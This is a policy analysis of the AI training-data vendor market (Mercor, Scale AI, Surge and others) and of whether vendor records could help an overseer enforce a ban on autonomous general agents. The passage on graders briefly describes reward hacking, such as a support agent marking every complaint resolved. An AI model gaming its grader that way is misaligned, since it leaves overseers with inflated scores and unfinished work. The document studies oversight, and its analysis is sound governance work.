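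The nine vendors' revenues give an HHI of about 2,010. Estimating Mercor's annual revenue as twice its first-half total, instead of 12 times its June revenue, lowers the HHI to about 1,770. The data are too uncertain to show reliably whether the HHI is above or below 1,800.

### How many vendors would have to report

Competition authorities care about concentration because a dominant seller can raise prices. An overseer only needs records that cover most of what developers buy, and the number of vendors that must report to provide them can be the same in markets with very different Herfindahl-Hirschman indices (HHIs).

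| | Equal leaders | Unequal leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of the top four | 18.75% each | 40%, 20%, 10%, 5% |
| HHI | 1,431 | 2,150 |
| Vendors needed to cover 50% of sales | 3 | 2 |
| Vendors needed to cover 75% of sales | 4 | 4 |
| Vendors needed to cover 90% of sales | 19 | 19 |

In both markets, an overseer can easily cover the first 75 percent of sales, but covering the next 15 percent requires monitoring 15 more firms. The long list of small vendors makes oversight expensive but barely affects the HHI. The 25 small firms in this example make a quarter of all sales but contribute only 25 points to the index.

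Mercor, Surge, Handshake, Scale and micro1 make 91 percent of the sales of the nine vendors in the table. If vendors outside the table earn another $630 million, a monitor would have to cover all nine to reach 90 percent of the market. Monitoring five or nine firms is manageable, since banking supervisors deal with far more.

Vendor reports that cover most of the market can still miss a particular developer. Suppose one developer spends $1 billion with the four largest vendors and another spends $50 million, all of it with small startups. Reports from the four would cover 95 percent of spending but none of the second developer's orders, so they would not help an overseer detect a project that developer was hiding.

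Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, often as their first customer and under exclusive contracts, while OpenAI buys from a smaller group. Four vendors' records would probably cover a smaller share of Anthropic's environment purchases than of OpenAI's, so an overseer would do better to set a target for each developer than one for the whole market.

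### Mergers and new entrants

Some firms are buying others. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, which had recreated hundreds of business applications and was already supplying Mercor and frontier developers. Riley reports that Mercor's chief executive, Foody, had personally invested in Deeptune less than four months before the purchase, and that Foody said his main reason was a possible acquisition. In January, Handshake bought Cleanlab, which helped it move into evaluations and environments.

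The HHI understates how much a merger of this kind helps an overseer. When firms with shares of *a* and *b* percent combine, the index rises by 2*ab*. If a vendor with 40 percent of the market buys one with 1 percent, the index rises by 80 points, which is below the 100-point threshold for presuming harm in a highly concentrated market under the 2023 guidelines. But the overseer has one fewer company to deal with, and the merged firm's records may show a task together with the software it was written for.

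Large vendors also have an advantage over startups because, as Sacra points out, Surge, Mercor and Turing are already in developers' budgets and can add environments to existing contracts at aggressive prices. Wing VC expects three to five leaders to emerge in the environment market by 2030, with one or two well ahead of the others. It thinks developers will concentrate their spending on a few vendors they trust as research partners, most of them specialists. Wing VC is a venture capital firm, and its argument that a few startups will be very successful is also an argument for investing in startups.

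But new vendors keep arriving, and some grow very fast. AfterQuery's reported valuation rose from $300 million in April 2026 to $3.2 billion in September. Bespoke Labs, which sells training data and environments, announced $40 million in funding in July. micro1 increased its annualized revenue from $100 million to $500 million in eight months, having raised only $41.6 million. Contrary Research takes this as evidence that others need little capital to copy the business of matching experts with developers.

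Buyers have reasons to encourage new vendors. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic wants many environment companies to compete because competition lowers prices and because the startups' investors in effect subsidize its purchases. To manage so many suppliers, Anthropic has built a platform for working with them and, in most fields, requires them to use particular software frameworks. This makes new vendors easier to add, so Anthropic has less reason to settle on four.

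The trade may also split by function. AI Engineer suggests that early vendors did everything themselves because the business was immature, and that separate firms could now compete to find experts, build environments, design rewards and run evaluations. A developer might then buy the parts of a single training project from four companies, none of which knew the project's purpose. This would be worse for an overseer than more vendors each selling complete projects.

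New vendors are also entering the market outside the United States. In September 2026, the Chinese data company UniPat, then less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Huxiu reports that Alibaba was rumoured to be leading the investment, with Tencent taking part. Dagher recounts that the American AI researcher Nathan Lambert visited most of the leading Chinese developers that spring and found "almost no data industry" by American standards. Both accounts may be right, because a valuation reflects what investors expect rather than what a company sells. But if UniPat and its competitors grow, a four-firm share based on American vendors will become a poorer guide to what Chinese developers buy.

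Overall, the market's leaders have changed more than its degree of concentration. In 2024 Surge and Scale AI were the largest vendors, Handshake hadn't yet entered the business, and Mercor was still mainly a hiring platform. Handshake and Mercor now account for about half of the revenue in the table, so an overseer using a list of important vendors from 2024 would miss about half of the sales it was meant to cover. A reporting rule should therefore apply to any vendor whose sales to frontier developers exceed a set amount. A threshold of $10 million a year would probably have covered every vendor in the table with a known revenue, while leaving out a startup with a single $300,000 contract each quarter.

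In *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, an article in The Information, Palazzolo warns that the startups' rapid growth may soon end. A downturn would probably leave fewer vendors to watch, but it might also mean that developers had found other ways to get their tasks.

### A small number of buyers

The buyers are at least as concentrated as the sellers. According to the leaked document, about 91 percent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, or roughly $559 million of the $614 million, came from companies that develop foundation models, the large general models on which other AI products run. The customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with newer developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, but the 91 percent figure doesn't show how much each spent.

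Surge also relies on a few customers. Sacra's *Mercor versus Scale and Surge* attributes Surge's estimated $1.2 billion of revenue in 2024 to about 12 frontier developers, an average of $100 million each. Meta spent $150 million with Surge that year, an eighth of the total, and Google's contract grew to more than $100 million a year. Most environment startups have even fewer customers. Such concentration is normal in this industry. Before chatbots, Scale AI earned more than 80 percent of its revenue from about five companies working on self-driving cars.

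Because there are so few buyers, the same dozen or so names should appear in every large vendor's records, and a $50 million order from an unfamiliar company would stand out to an overseer. The overseer could also compare what different vendors report about the same developer.

It also makes the vendors vulnerable to their customers. A vendor that loses an average client might lose a twelfth of its revenue, and a startup with a single customer would lose everything. Sources disagree about how easily a developer can leave a vendor. Dagher argues that switching away from the experienced vendors is too costly, because years of work with developers have given them knowledge that others lack. Contrary Research considers switching costs low, since most developers already have contracts with several competing vendors. Developers' behaviour supports Contrary Research's view. OpenAI dropped Surge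 in 2025 while continuing to buy from Mercor and Invisible, and Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026. Dagher's point may still hold for a developer that wanted to leave all the leading vendors at once.

Mercor expects to become less dependent on model developers. 周 reports that it has forecast revenue of nearly $69 billion in 2030 to investors, with 57 percent coming from the world's 2,000 or so largest companies and less than a third from model developers. These are fundraising projections and should be discounted heavily. But on Mercor's numbers, a third of revenue would still be $23 billion, more than 12 times what developers were paying it in June 2026. An overseer would have to separate developers' orders from those of banks and other large companies training models for their own use.

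## What a vendor can learn about a client's model

Premise 2 is that vendors can see what their clients are training models to do. A vendor usually knows which skill a client wants, and often how badly current models perform it. It knows much less about how the client uses the material after delivery, and almost nothing about the training tasks the client gets elsewhere.

### What passes between developer and vendor

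A custom order begins with a specification. For the spreadsheet agent, the client might request 300 tasks of the kind a financial analyst does, list the software tools the model will have and set a minimum length for each task. The vendor needs these details to hire the right experts, so it learns the occupation and the type of work even if the client doesn't share its plans. Sometimes the vendor also knows the product. In the talk that Sequoia Capital published, Foody says that Mercor's first big project was deep research, a type of agent that searches the web and writes reports.

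Some clients reveal more because they want advice. Sean Cai writes in *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, an essay about the market in early 2026, that many researchers don't know exactly what data they need and look for vendors who can help them work it out. These vendors hear about a line of research before the developer has settled on it.

Instructions to contractors can be very specific. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* summarizes a Business Insider investigation of project documents that Scale AI had left open to anyone with the link. The documents included at least seven confidential manuals for work on Bard, then Google's chatbot. The manuals described Bard's weaknesses, such as difficulty with complex questions, and included instructions for addressing them.

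The vendor then has to try the tasks on a model to make sure they are hard enough. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), which draws on interviews with more than 30 data workers for The Verge and New York Magazine, describes Mercor projects that ask experts for "stumpers", or requests that the model gets wrong. The vendor Chakra says in *RL environments are worthless* that developers generally expect a model given five attempts to solve a task less than 30 percent of the time. At that limit, the model would succeed on about 7 percent of single attempts (1 − 0.93⁵ ≈ 0.30). A vendor that checks 300 tasks against this standard has measured the model's ability at that kind of work fairly well.

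These measurements are confidential only when the model is unreleased, because anyone can test a public one. A vendor with access to an unreleased model learns about a product that the public may not see for months. Clients sometimes give vendors this access. Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), a Reuters report, says that Scale's customers often share proprietary data and prototype products with it.

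Testing also produces a record of how the model failed. Centific, another vendor, says the standard delivery consists of a sandbox (an isolated copy of the software), a batch of model attempts and a failure report. For the spreadsheet agent, the report might record that the model writes correct formulas but loses track of its instructions after 40 steps. Such reports can be wrong. Centific warns that a broken connection to a software tool can make a model look bad at retrying. Auriel W, who worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, describes a simulated customer database that returns old records, which makes an agent look incompetent even though its decisions are sensible. An overseer who relied on failure reports would repeat these mistakes.

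The trajectories are better evidence, but one of the main complaints on Auriel W's blog is that vendors don't read them. A vendor could therefore have detailed recordings of a client's model at work and know little about what they contain. An overseer with the power to examine the recordings might learn more than the vendor's staff had.

A vendor can learn from a grader's design what the client counts as good behaviour. Suppose two developers order the same spreadsheet tasks. One wants the grader to deduct points if the model changes a financial forecast without asking for approval, and the other wants it to deduct points whenever the model stops to ask a question. The second developer appears to want an agent that works without supervision.

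Vendors and clients may revise a grader many times, mainly because of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a support agent might learn to mark every complaint as resolved. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking a grader against reward hacking takes "many many iterations". If the client sends back examples of its model cheating, the vendor learns something about how the model behaves with each round of repairs.

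Repeat orders show how the client's needs change. Dagher describes developers running experiments, finding what the model still can't do and returning for material to fill the gaps. If a client first buys one-hour spreadsheet tasks and later asks for week-long financial projects, the vendor can infer that the client wants longer independent work and probably that its model has improved. It is harder to infer why a client stops ordering, since the model may have mastered the skill or the client may have been disappointed with the data. According to Huxiu, model developers now run ablations, which compare training with and without a particular dataset, and blacklist vendors whose data turns out to be a mess. If the developer doesn't share the results, the vendor knows only that the orders have stopped.

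### Two accounts of what vendors know

Published accounts seem to disagree about how much a vendor can learn about a client's model. Hovde (2025) argues in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, a white paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that vendors that work closely with developers can learn a lot about models in development and the capabilities developers are trying to improve. Barber and Denain write that environment companies don't always have "full visibility" into how clients use their products.

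Hovde's claim is mainly about which skills the environments teach, while Barber and Denain's example is about the training method. They describe a founder who couldn't tell how much clients used environments for reinforcement learning and how much they used them to generate model solutions for imitation. The founder didn't express any doubt about which skills the environments taught. A vendor that builds a spreadsheet copy can know that its client wants a better spreadsheet agent without knowing how the client will train it.

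Neither account has much direct evidence. Barber and Denain quote only the one founder on this point. Hovde cites a 2023 OpenAI announcement that Scale would help businesses fine-tune (adapt) OpenAI's models for their own purposes, but that partnership shows little about what Scale knew of OpenAI's unreleased models. The leaked Google manuals and the Reuters report support Hovde's conclusion better than the announcement does.

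Developers also treat their orders as revealing. Perrigo (2025) reports in *How Meta's $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry* that AI companies closely guard what they ask experts to do because secrecy helps them stay ahead of rivals. Barber and Denain list keeping training priorities confidential as one reason developers make environments themselves.

For an overseer enforcing a ban on autonomous general agents, what an agent can do matters more than how it learned to do it. An agent that learned a wide range of office work by imitation would violate the ban just as much as one that learned by trial and error. It is a more serious problem if the vendor can't tell whether a client is using its tasks for training or evaluation, because a developer obeying the ban might buy long, unsupervised tasks to confirm that its models can't do them. Training is the safer guess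 today, since developers apparently order far more training material than benchmarks, but a ban could easily change that.

### What narrows a vendor's view

Some clients keep the most informative parts of the work in-house. Cai describes developers that have their own environments and ask vendors only for experts' reasoning, written to the developer's specification. Cai also says that by January 2026 many leading developers had come to prefer buying raw data over complete environments, because newer vendors' environments were so poor. A vendor that sells recordings of accountants at work knows the client is interested in accounting, but because it doesn't design the grader or test the tasks, it can't tell whether the client wants a model that assists accountants or one that replaces them.

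OpenAI processes contractors' data through a private platform called Feather, according to Kourabi and Patel. When experts work on a client's platform, the vendor may have only their names, professions and hours, unless the contract entitles it to copies of what they produce.

Developers also divide their purchases. Anthropic buys from many environment companies, and Kourabi and Patel report that researchers on different teams at Google DeepMind choose environments for their own projects. A vendor that serves one of those teams could understand that team's project very well and know nothing about the others. Large research organizations naturally buy this way, so the division needn't be an attempt to hide anything.

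With ready-made products, the vendor decides what to make before it has a buyer. AI Engineer describes a sales method that Cai criticizes. In this method, a vendor collects questions that a model answers differently from experts, packages them as a difficult benchmark and then sells data to improve performance on it. The buyer's interest is still evidence, because nobody has to buy the data. But the choice of tasks reflects what the vendor thought it could sell, and the buyer may only want a better score on the benchmark.

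The people who write the tasks usually know least about the client. According to Dzieza, managers refer to "the client" and give projects code names, and contracts forbid workers who learn the client's identity from telling even their colleagues. One Mercor agreement lets workers say only that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. They may not know the purpose of the work either. One former tutor marked where speech started and ended in recordings, to the millisecond, and could only guess that this would help a chatbot hold natural conversations.

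Large projects divide the work further. In what Mercor calls "world-building", a team of professionals acts out a business project, such as a fictional mining company considering a move into data centres. The team uses its own email, calendar and chat accounts and produces a hundred or more documents. A second team then uses the documents to write tasks that the model fails. Workers on one consulting project could tell from the number in their team's name, 133, that there were probably many similar teams, but not whether hundreds or thousands of people were involved.

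Secrecy of this kind limits what an overseer could learn by interviewing workers, but the vendor's management still knows who the client is, because someone there signs the contract, assigns the code name and sends the invoice. Mercor also requires many of its workers to install software that records their working time to the second, so it could probably report how many hours each profession spent on a client's project. An overseer would need the contract to identify the client and the tasks to see what the client wanted.

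### What pooled records would add

A single large vendor's records cover several competing AI developers. Mercor, for example, could compare orders from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, even if none of them could see the others' orders. It would not see what those developers bought from Surge, Turing or a small startup.

Pooling several vendors' records would fill that gap. A developer might buy legal tasks from one vendor, a copy of an office messaging program from another and simulated colleagues from a third. Together, these purchases suggest that it wants an agent that can do a lawyer's job inside a company. Pooled records would also show whether a developer has changed its plans or only its supplier. If it stops buying spreadsheet tasks from one vendor and starts buying them from another, it probably still wants a spreadsheet agent.

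The records would even include some developers that the overseer couldn't inspect, such as the Chinese companies that buy from American vendors.

The overseer could combine the records only if vendors used the same name for each client and described the work in similar terms. A code name or a label such as "enterprise data" would be useless. A workable report might give the client's legal name, the occupations and software involved, the typical length of a task, the number of expert hours and whether the client intended the material for training or evaluation. The vendor could fill in most of this from its own files, but it would often have to rely on the client's account of the intended use.

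Pooling would also put several developers' research plans in one place. Hovde warns that foreign investors could use a stake in a vendor to obtain trade secrets from leading developers, and a central archive would be a more attractive target than any one vendor. Attackers obtained about four terabytes of data from Mercor in 2026. An overseer could reduce the risk by collecting summaries and leaving the tasks, graders and trajectories with the vendors until it had a reason to ask for them. But a summary would probably omit details such as a penalty for asking questions, which may be the best evidence of what a developer is building.

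### How much an order should change an overseer's mind

An order is strong evidence of a violation only if violators are much more likely to place it than compliant developers are. The following numbers are invented to show the size of the effect. Suppose that before looking at any records, an overseer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a particular developer is breaking a ban on autonomous general agents. If a share *v* of violators and a share *c* of compliant developers place a certain order, the probability that a developer who places it is a violator is:

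0.05*v* / (0.05*v* + 0.95*c*)

| | Violators who place it | Compliant developers who place it | Probability of a violation after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common order | 100% | 90% | 5.5% |
| Distinctive order | 90% | 10% | 32% |

The common order barely changes the overseer's estimate because nearly every developer places it, violator or not. The distinctive order raises the estimate more than sixfold, but a developer who places it is still more likely to be innocent than guilty. That would justify asking questions or inspecting the developer, but not punishing it. In a market with 12 developers, an overseer would have to investigate about 11 if it followed up every common order, but fewer than two if it followed up every distinctive one.

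The same arithmetic shows why pooling is valuable. Suppose a developer splits its purchases among five vendors, and each receives a common type of order. Even if the overseer treated the five orders as independent evidence, they would raise the probability to only about 8 percent. But if few compliant developers would buy all five kinds of work, the combination could raise the probability to 32 percent.

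An overseer who counts related purchases as independent evidence will also be overconfident. Two independent orders of the distinctive kind would raise the probability to 81 percent. But a developer that buys week-long projects may need simulated colleagues for them whatever it is building, so those two purchases may not be independent.

Most real orders, like the one for pivot-table tasks, are probably of the common kind. Even an order for a simulated consulting firm is weak evidence if the firm could be used to train an assistant that drafts slides for a human consultant.

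An order for environments that cover a whole job suggests more about what the client is building. *Sweatshop data is over*, by the vendor Mechanize, describes environments for training an AI "to fully assume the role of an infrastructure engineer", including building systems that withstand failures and keeping them secure. A developer that buys these environments probably wants an agent that can work for long periods without direction. But it might want the agent for only one occupation, and a ban on *general* agents might allow that.

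The clearest sign of a general agent would probably be an order for long projects in many unrelated occupations, with graders that reward finishing without human help, followed by repeat orders for still longer projects. Breadth alone could indicate a chatbot that answers questions about everything, and long tasks alone could indicate a specialized coding agent. The graders help to distinguish an agent that works under supervision from one that doesn't. Tasks in AI research, which Kourabi and Patel say Google DeepMind's teams have sought, are not specific to general agents, but they would also deserve attention because they could help a developer automate its own work.

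Nobody can use today's market to estimate how distinctive this combination would be under a ban. Building general agents is currently legal, so developers have no reason to avoid such purchases, and most of the leading ones may well make them. A ban would presumably make the combination rarer among compliant developers, and so more informative, but it would also give violators a reason to make the most revealing tasks themselves. If half of the violators who would have placed the distinctive order made the tasks themselves instead, an order would raise the probability of a violation from 5 percent to 19 percent, rather than 32 percent. The absence of an order would lower it to about 3 percent, rather than 0.6 percent.

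## What the Meta–Scale AI deal revealed about who bought from whom

An overseer with the power to read vendors' contracts would know who their clients were. Without that power, premise 3 (that an overseer can identify the clients) depends on what vendors, developers and their employees let slip. They let slip an unusual amount in June 2025, when Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI. Within a week, reporters had learned which of Meta's competitors were leaving Scale, how much the largest of them was spending there, and that another had started to leave months earlier.

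### Scale's clients before the deal

Scale's biggest clients were publicly known. *Google abandons $200M Scale AI partnership after Meta's $14.3B stake* (Buntz, 2025) listed Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the US Army, the US Air Force and the law firm DLA Piper. *Meta's $15 billion investment in Scale AI comes with a hidden perk* (Albergotti, 2025), published two days before the companies announced the deal, described Scale's clients as almost the entire top tier of AI companies.

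An overseer couldn't do much with such lists. They contain no amounts, so a client that spends $150 million a year looks the same as one that has bought a single dataset. They also go out of date. OpenAI had begun to leave Scale months before Buntz listed it. It's also unclear from Albergotti's description whether Anthropic was a client. Perrigo asked Anthropic for comment that week and got no response.

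### Meta's stake

Meta and Scale announced the deal on June 12, 2025. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Scale, put the investment at $14.35 billion, which most press reports give as $14.3 billion. Meta received 49 percent of the company, which implies a total value of about $29.3 billion (14.35 ÷ 0.49), roughly twice Scale's previous valuation.

Meta's stake in Scale carries no voting rights, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Alexandr Wang, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, moved to Meta to work on what the company calls superintelligence, but kept a seat on Scale's board. Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive.

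Two people told Albergotti that a large part of the money Meta paid in the deal was an advance payment for data that Scale would produce for Meta. But in its quarterly report, which the site Equibles reproduces, Meta recorded $13.79 billion of the price as an investment in Scale's shares. If the total was $14.35 billion, that leaves about $560 million, or 4 percent, for everything else, and Meta didn't explain what that covered. Either the advance payment was much smaller than Albergotti's sources suggested, or Meta counted it as part of the price of the shares.

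### The clients that left

By June 12, Forbes was reporting that OpenAI had been winding down its work with Scale for months. A day later, Reuters reported that Google planned to leave as well. According to the Reuters article, which Ada Derana carried, Google was Scale's largest customer, having spent about $150 million with it in 2024 and planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Google had been trying to spread its work among more vendors for over a year, but the deal led it to try to end all its key contracts with Scale, and it spoke to several competing vendors that week.

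Reuters reported much less about the other clients. Microsoft was backing away, and one source said that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wanted to leave. OpenAI had cut back several months earlier and spent far less than Google. All of this came from unnamed sources. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment.

OpenAI's public statements were confusing. Just after the deal, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference in Paris that OpenAI would keep working with Scale as one of its many data vendors. *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* (Nolan, 2025) quoted her on June 16 as saying, "We don't want to ice the ecosystem, because acquisitions are going to happen." Two days later, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company was phasing Scale out.

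*OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reports the spokesperson's account that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data and that the wind-down had begun before Meta's investment. According to the spokesperson, OpenAI had concluded over the previous six to 12 months that it needed more specialized data than Scale could provide. Friar's remarks and the spokesperson's account could both be literally true, since a company can keep working with a vendor while phasing it out. But the unnamed sources gave a more accurate picture than Friar, whose remarks would have led anyone relying on them to expect OpenAI to stay.

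On June 16, Perrigo reported that spokespeople for OpenAI and Google had declined to comment but had each pointed to press reports that their companies were winding down their work with Scale. This was a form of indirect confirmation, since a company would be unlikely to point to a report it thought was false.

| Client | What became public | Who disclosed it | Spending with Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
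| Google | Planned to leave all its key contracts | Unnamed sources (Ada Derana); a spokesperson pointed to the reports (Perrigo) | About $150 million in 2024; $200 million planned for 2025 |
| OpenAI | Had been leaving since before the deal | Unnamed sources, then a spokesperson (Metz) | Far less than Google |
| Microsoft | Was backing away | Unnamed sources (Ada Derana) | – |
| xAI | Wanted to leave | One unnamed source (Ada Derana) | – |

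A dash means these sources give no figure. The evidence is strong for Google and OpenAI but thin for xAI's departure, although the exposed Scale documents that TechRepublic described confirm that xAI was a client.

### Scale's assurances and its competitors' gains

Scale tried to reassure its remaining clients. On June 18, *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025) promised that Scale would not give Meta access to its internal systems or to other customers' confidential information. It said that Scale kept each client's data separate, that Wang would take no part in daily operations, and that directors would withdraw from discussions in which they had a conflict of interest. In a letter that month, Droege insisted that Scale was still independent and would continue to serve model developers. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Scale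 AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025), he also said that Meta, a customer since 2019, had no "preferential access."

These assurances evidently didn't satisfy everyone. In mid-July, Scale laid off 200 employees, about 14 percent of its staff, Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune's AI newsletter. Droege wrote in a memo that Scale had expanded its generative AI work too quickly. But in the same memo, quoted by The American Bazaar, he also hoped to "win back customers that have slowed down work with us". He didn't name them, but the memo is still useful evidence because in it Scale's own chief executive acknowledges that some clients had cut back.

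By September, Droege was more upbeat, saying that Scale had grown every month since the deal, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). This could be true even if Google had left, because Meta had agreed to expand its business with Scale substantially, and its orders might have replaced Google's planned spending of about $17 million a month. Outsiders can't check this because Scale doesn't publish its revenue by client.

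Competing vendors said they were gaining the work Scale had lost. Handshake's chief executive, Garrett Lord, said demand had tripled overnight. Turing's chief executive, Jonathan Siddharth, told Perrigo that the company had added potential contracts worth $50 million in two weeks. The head of Labelbox expected customers leaving Scale to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of the year.

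The Labelbox forecast looks too high. About half of 2025 remained, so Google had perhaps $100 million of its planned spending left to move. At the lower estimate of its 2024 revenue, Scale earned about $435 million in half a year. To gain even $200 million by December, Labelbox would have needed nearly half of that amount, while Handshake, Turing and Mercor were competing for the same customers. All these executives had an interest in making the exodus sound large, and none named a client that had switched.

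Meta still used another vendor, Mercor, after paying for nearly half of Scale. It was a Mercor customer when Mercor had a security breach in March 2026, nine months after the deal. An overseer who checked only Scale's records would have missed some of Meta's orders.

### What an outsider could infer

The episode identified several of Scale's clients with reasonable confidence and gave some idea of how much at least one of them, Google, spent. Google's $150 million was 10 to 17 percent of Scale's 2024 revenue, depending on the revenue estimate used.

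The share of Google's purchasing that went through Scale is more useful to an overseer. Lord told Perrigo that each leading AI company was spending around $1 billion a year on human data. At that rate, the $200 million Google planned to spend with Scale would have been about a fifth of its total. Google also had a contract with Surge worth more than $100 million a year, so the two vendors' records together would have covered roughly 30 percent of its purchases. Lord sells this kind of data and may have overstated what developers spend on it, in which case the two vendors' share would be larger.

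The timing was only roughly clear. Google began trying to leave within days of the first reports of Meta's investment, while OpenAI had made its decision at some point in the previous year. Neither company said when its last order would end, and a phase-out can take months.

The disclosures contained almost nothing about what the clients had ordered. Reuters connected Google's purchases with Gemini, its family of AI models, but not with a particular version or skill. Little can be inferred from the total spent either. Reuters reported that one expert annotation could cost as much as $100, so $200 million might have paid for two million annotations, but it might equally have paid for 100,000 software tasks at $2,000 each. The annotations could be for improving a chatbot, and the software tasks for building an autonomous programmer.

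OpenAI came closest to describing what data it wanted. Metz linked OpenAI's search for more specialized data to its work on reasoning models and on agents that need little human input. This is relevant to an overseer concerned about autonomous agents, but it told the public little that was new because OpenAI was already selling such products.

Outsiders also couldn't follow the work to its new vendors. An unnamed person told Metz that OpenAI was relying more on newer providers such as Mercor. Reuters reported that Google was talking to several of Scale's competitors but didn't say which ones won the contracts. An overseer monitoring Google would therefore have known that it was leaving Scale, but not whose records to request next.

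It is hard to tell from public sources whether OpenAI and Google are still Scale customers, eighteen months after their departures were widely reported. In December 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) described both companies as clients of the Scale team that had lost staff. A few days earlier, Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) had listed Scale's clients as the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the US Defense Department. Faisal may have been describing former clients, or Google and OpenAI may have kept some work at Scale or returned to it.

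Outsiders know much more about Scale's government business. Axios reported a contract with the Defense Department worth up to $100 million and an earlier one with the US Army worth $99 million. The buyer and the amount are therefore public for both contracts. Among private developers, this information became public only for Google, through leaks.

### What the clients' fear says about vendors' knowledge

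Developers' reaction to the deal supports premise 2, that vendors can see what their clients are training models to do. Five sources told Reuters that Meta's competitors worried about exposing their research priorities and plans. Meta's stake in Scale would hardly matter to them if vendors held only invoices and harmless samples. Lord compared the deal to a carmaker letting a competitor into its factory to see how it runs.

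The safeguards make this evidence stronger. Meta's shares carried no votes, and Meta told its investors it had no significant influence over Scale's operations. Scale had promised to keep clients' information away from Meta, and breaking that promise could have destroyed its business. Google apparently still wanted to leave, despite this strong legal and commercial protection. It seems to have thought that even a small chance of a leak was too risky.

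But developers had other reasons to leave. OpenAI's decision is poor evidence of fear, because it came before the deal and OpenAI attributed it to the quality of Scale's expertise. Google had also wanted more vendors for some time. A client might also have worried that Scale would put Meta's orders first, or might have disliked enriching a competitor. Leaving was also fairly easy, so even a modest fear could have been enough to prompt it. Two sources told Reuters that the structure of its contracts would let Google move quickly.

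Google's change of plan is the best evidence that fear mattered. Before the deal, Google was adding other vendors but still planned to spend a third more with Scale than it had in 2024. After the deal, it wanted to move all its key contracts. Scale's ownership and leadership had changed, but its prices and data quality can't have changed much in a few days, so the timing fits the sources' explanation.

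The fear may have been as much about Wang as about Scale's files. He had run the company while it worked for Meta's competitors, and he took whatever he had learned with him to Meta. Technical barriers between clients' data can't prevent that. Sina Finance now describes him as both Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer. This suggests that an overseer could learn as much from questioning a vendor's senior staff as from reading its records.

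Information that would help Meta wouldn't necessarily help an overseer. Meta employs researchers who could recognize a promising technique from a few sample tasks, and would only need to learn what to try next. An overseer enforcing a ban on autonomous general agents would have to establish what the finished system was for, which is harder. But an overseer with legal powers could demand complete records, not just the fragments that Meta's competitors worried might leak.

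### Whether it would happen again

The disclosures depended on an unusual conflict of interest. Scale sold to several competing developers, and one of them, Meta, bought a large stake in it. The others then had a reason to leave quickly and to say publicly that their secrets were safe. Competing vendors wanted to advertise the departures, and reporters had an obvious story to pursue.

If another developer bought into a vendor, some of the vendor's other clients would probably leave too, revealing who had been buying from it. Axios compared the Scale deal to Microsoft's arrangement with the chatbot company Inflection and Google's with Character.AI, in which a large company took the people and technology it wanted without buying the whole startup. Deals between vendors are less revealing. When Mercor bought Deeptune, for example, Deeptune's clients weren't left buying from a competitor, so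 they had no comparable reason to leave.

Ordinary changes at a vendor seem to reveal much less. In *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, Dina (2026) treated Scale's change of leadership that July as a sign that the company was turning towards business customers. When Scale later appointed a new finance chief, Meta was the only frontier developer in Sina Finance's list of Scale's clients.

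A vendor's troubles can also bring its clients into the news. When the data-labelling company Sama began to liquidate in November 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) named two of Sama's past clients in the headline. But the relationships an overseer would have read about had already ended.

OpenAI's departure from Scale is probably the best example of how a lab can change vendors without press coverage when there is no deal to report. At some point between mid-2024 and mid-2025, OpenAI decided that Scale no longer suited it and began moving its work elsewhere. The press reported this in June 2025, when Meta's investment made Scale's clients newsworthy. An overseer who relied on the press could have spent months looking for OpenAI's orders at a vendor it was already leaving.

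## Other ways outsiders have identified the vendors' clients

Developers rarely buy stakes in their vendors, so an overseer without legal powers would usually have to identify clients in other ways. It could read vendors' websites, leaked documents, job advertisements, stolen files, rivals' accusations and investigative journalism. Sales by American vendors to Chinese developers are the best test of these methods, because several reporters investigated them and one vendor eventually confirmed part of their findings.

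### Customer pages and fundraising documents

Vendors' own lists of customers are easy to find and probably accurate, since a false claim would annoy companies the vendor depends on. But they go out of date, like the press's lists of Scale's clients, and the vendor chooses whom to include, so a company missing from a list may still be a client. *The $500M Side Door*, an article in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk that retells a Forbes investigation, reports that Surge AI has listed the US Army and the US Air Force as customers, besides the four American developers it names as partners. Yet when Forbes asked about Chinese developers, Surge said it didn't disclose its customers.

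Fundraising documents are more reliable on amounts, because a company that misleads investors can end up in court. They can also be recent. The Information reported on Mercor's financial document on July 21, 2026, three weeks after the end of the half-year it covered. 茄子 adds that Mercor's fundraising materials named the bank Citi, the payments company Ramp and the investment firm Blue Owl as customers. Mercor was trying to persuade investors that it could sell to companies other than AI developers, which is probably why it chose those names. 茄子's list of Mercor's main customers includes no Chinese developers, although Forbes reported two weeks later that Chinese developers had supplied about 2 percent of its revenue from April to June. An overseer also can't count on getting such documents, because someone has to leak them and most vendors raise money only every year or two.

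### Job advertisements

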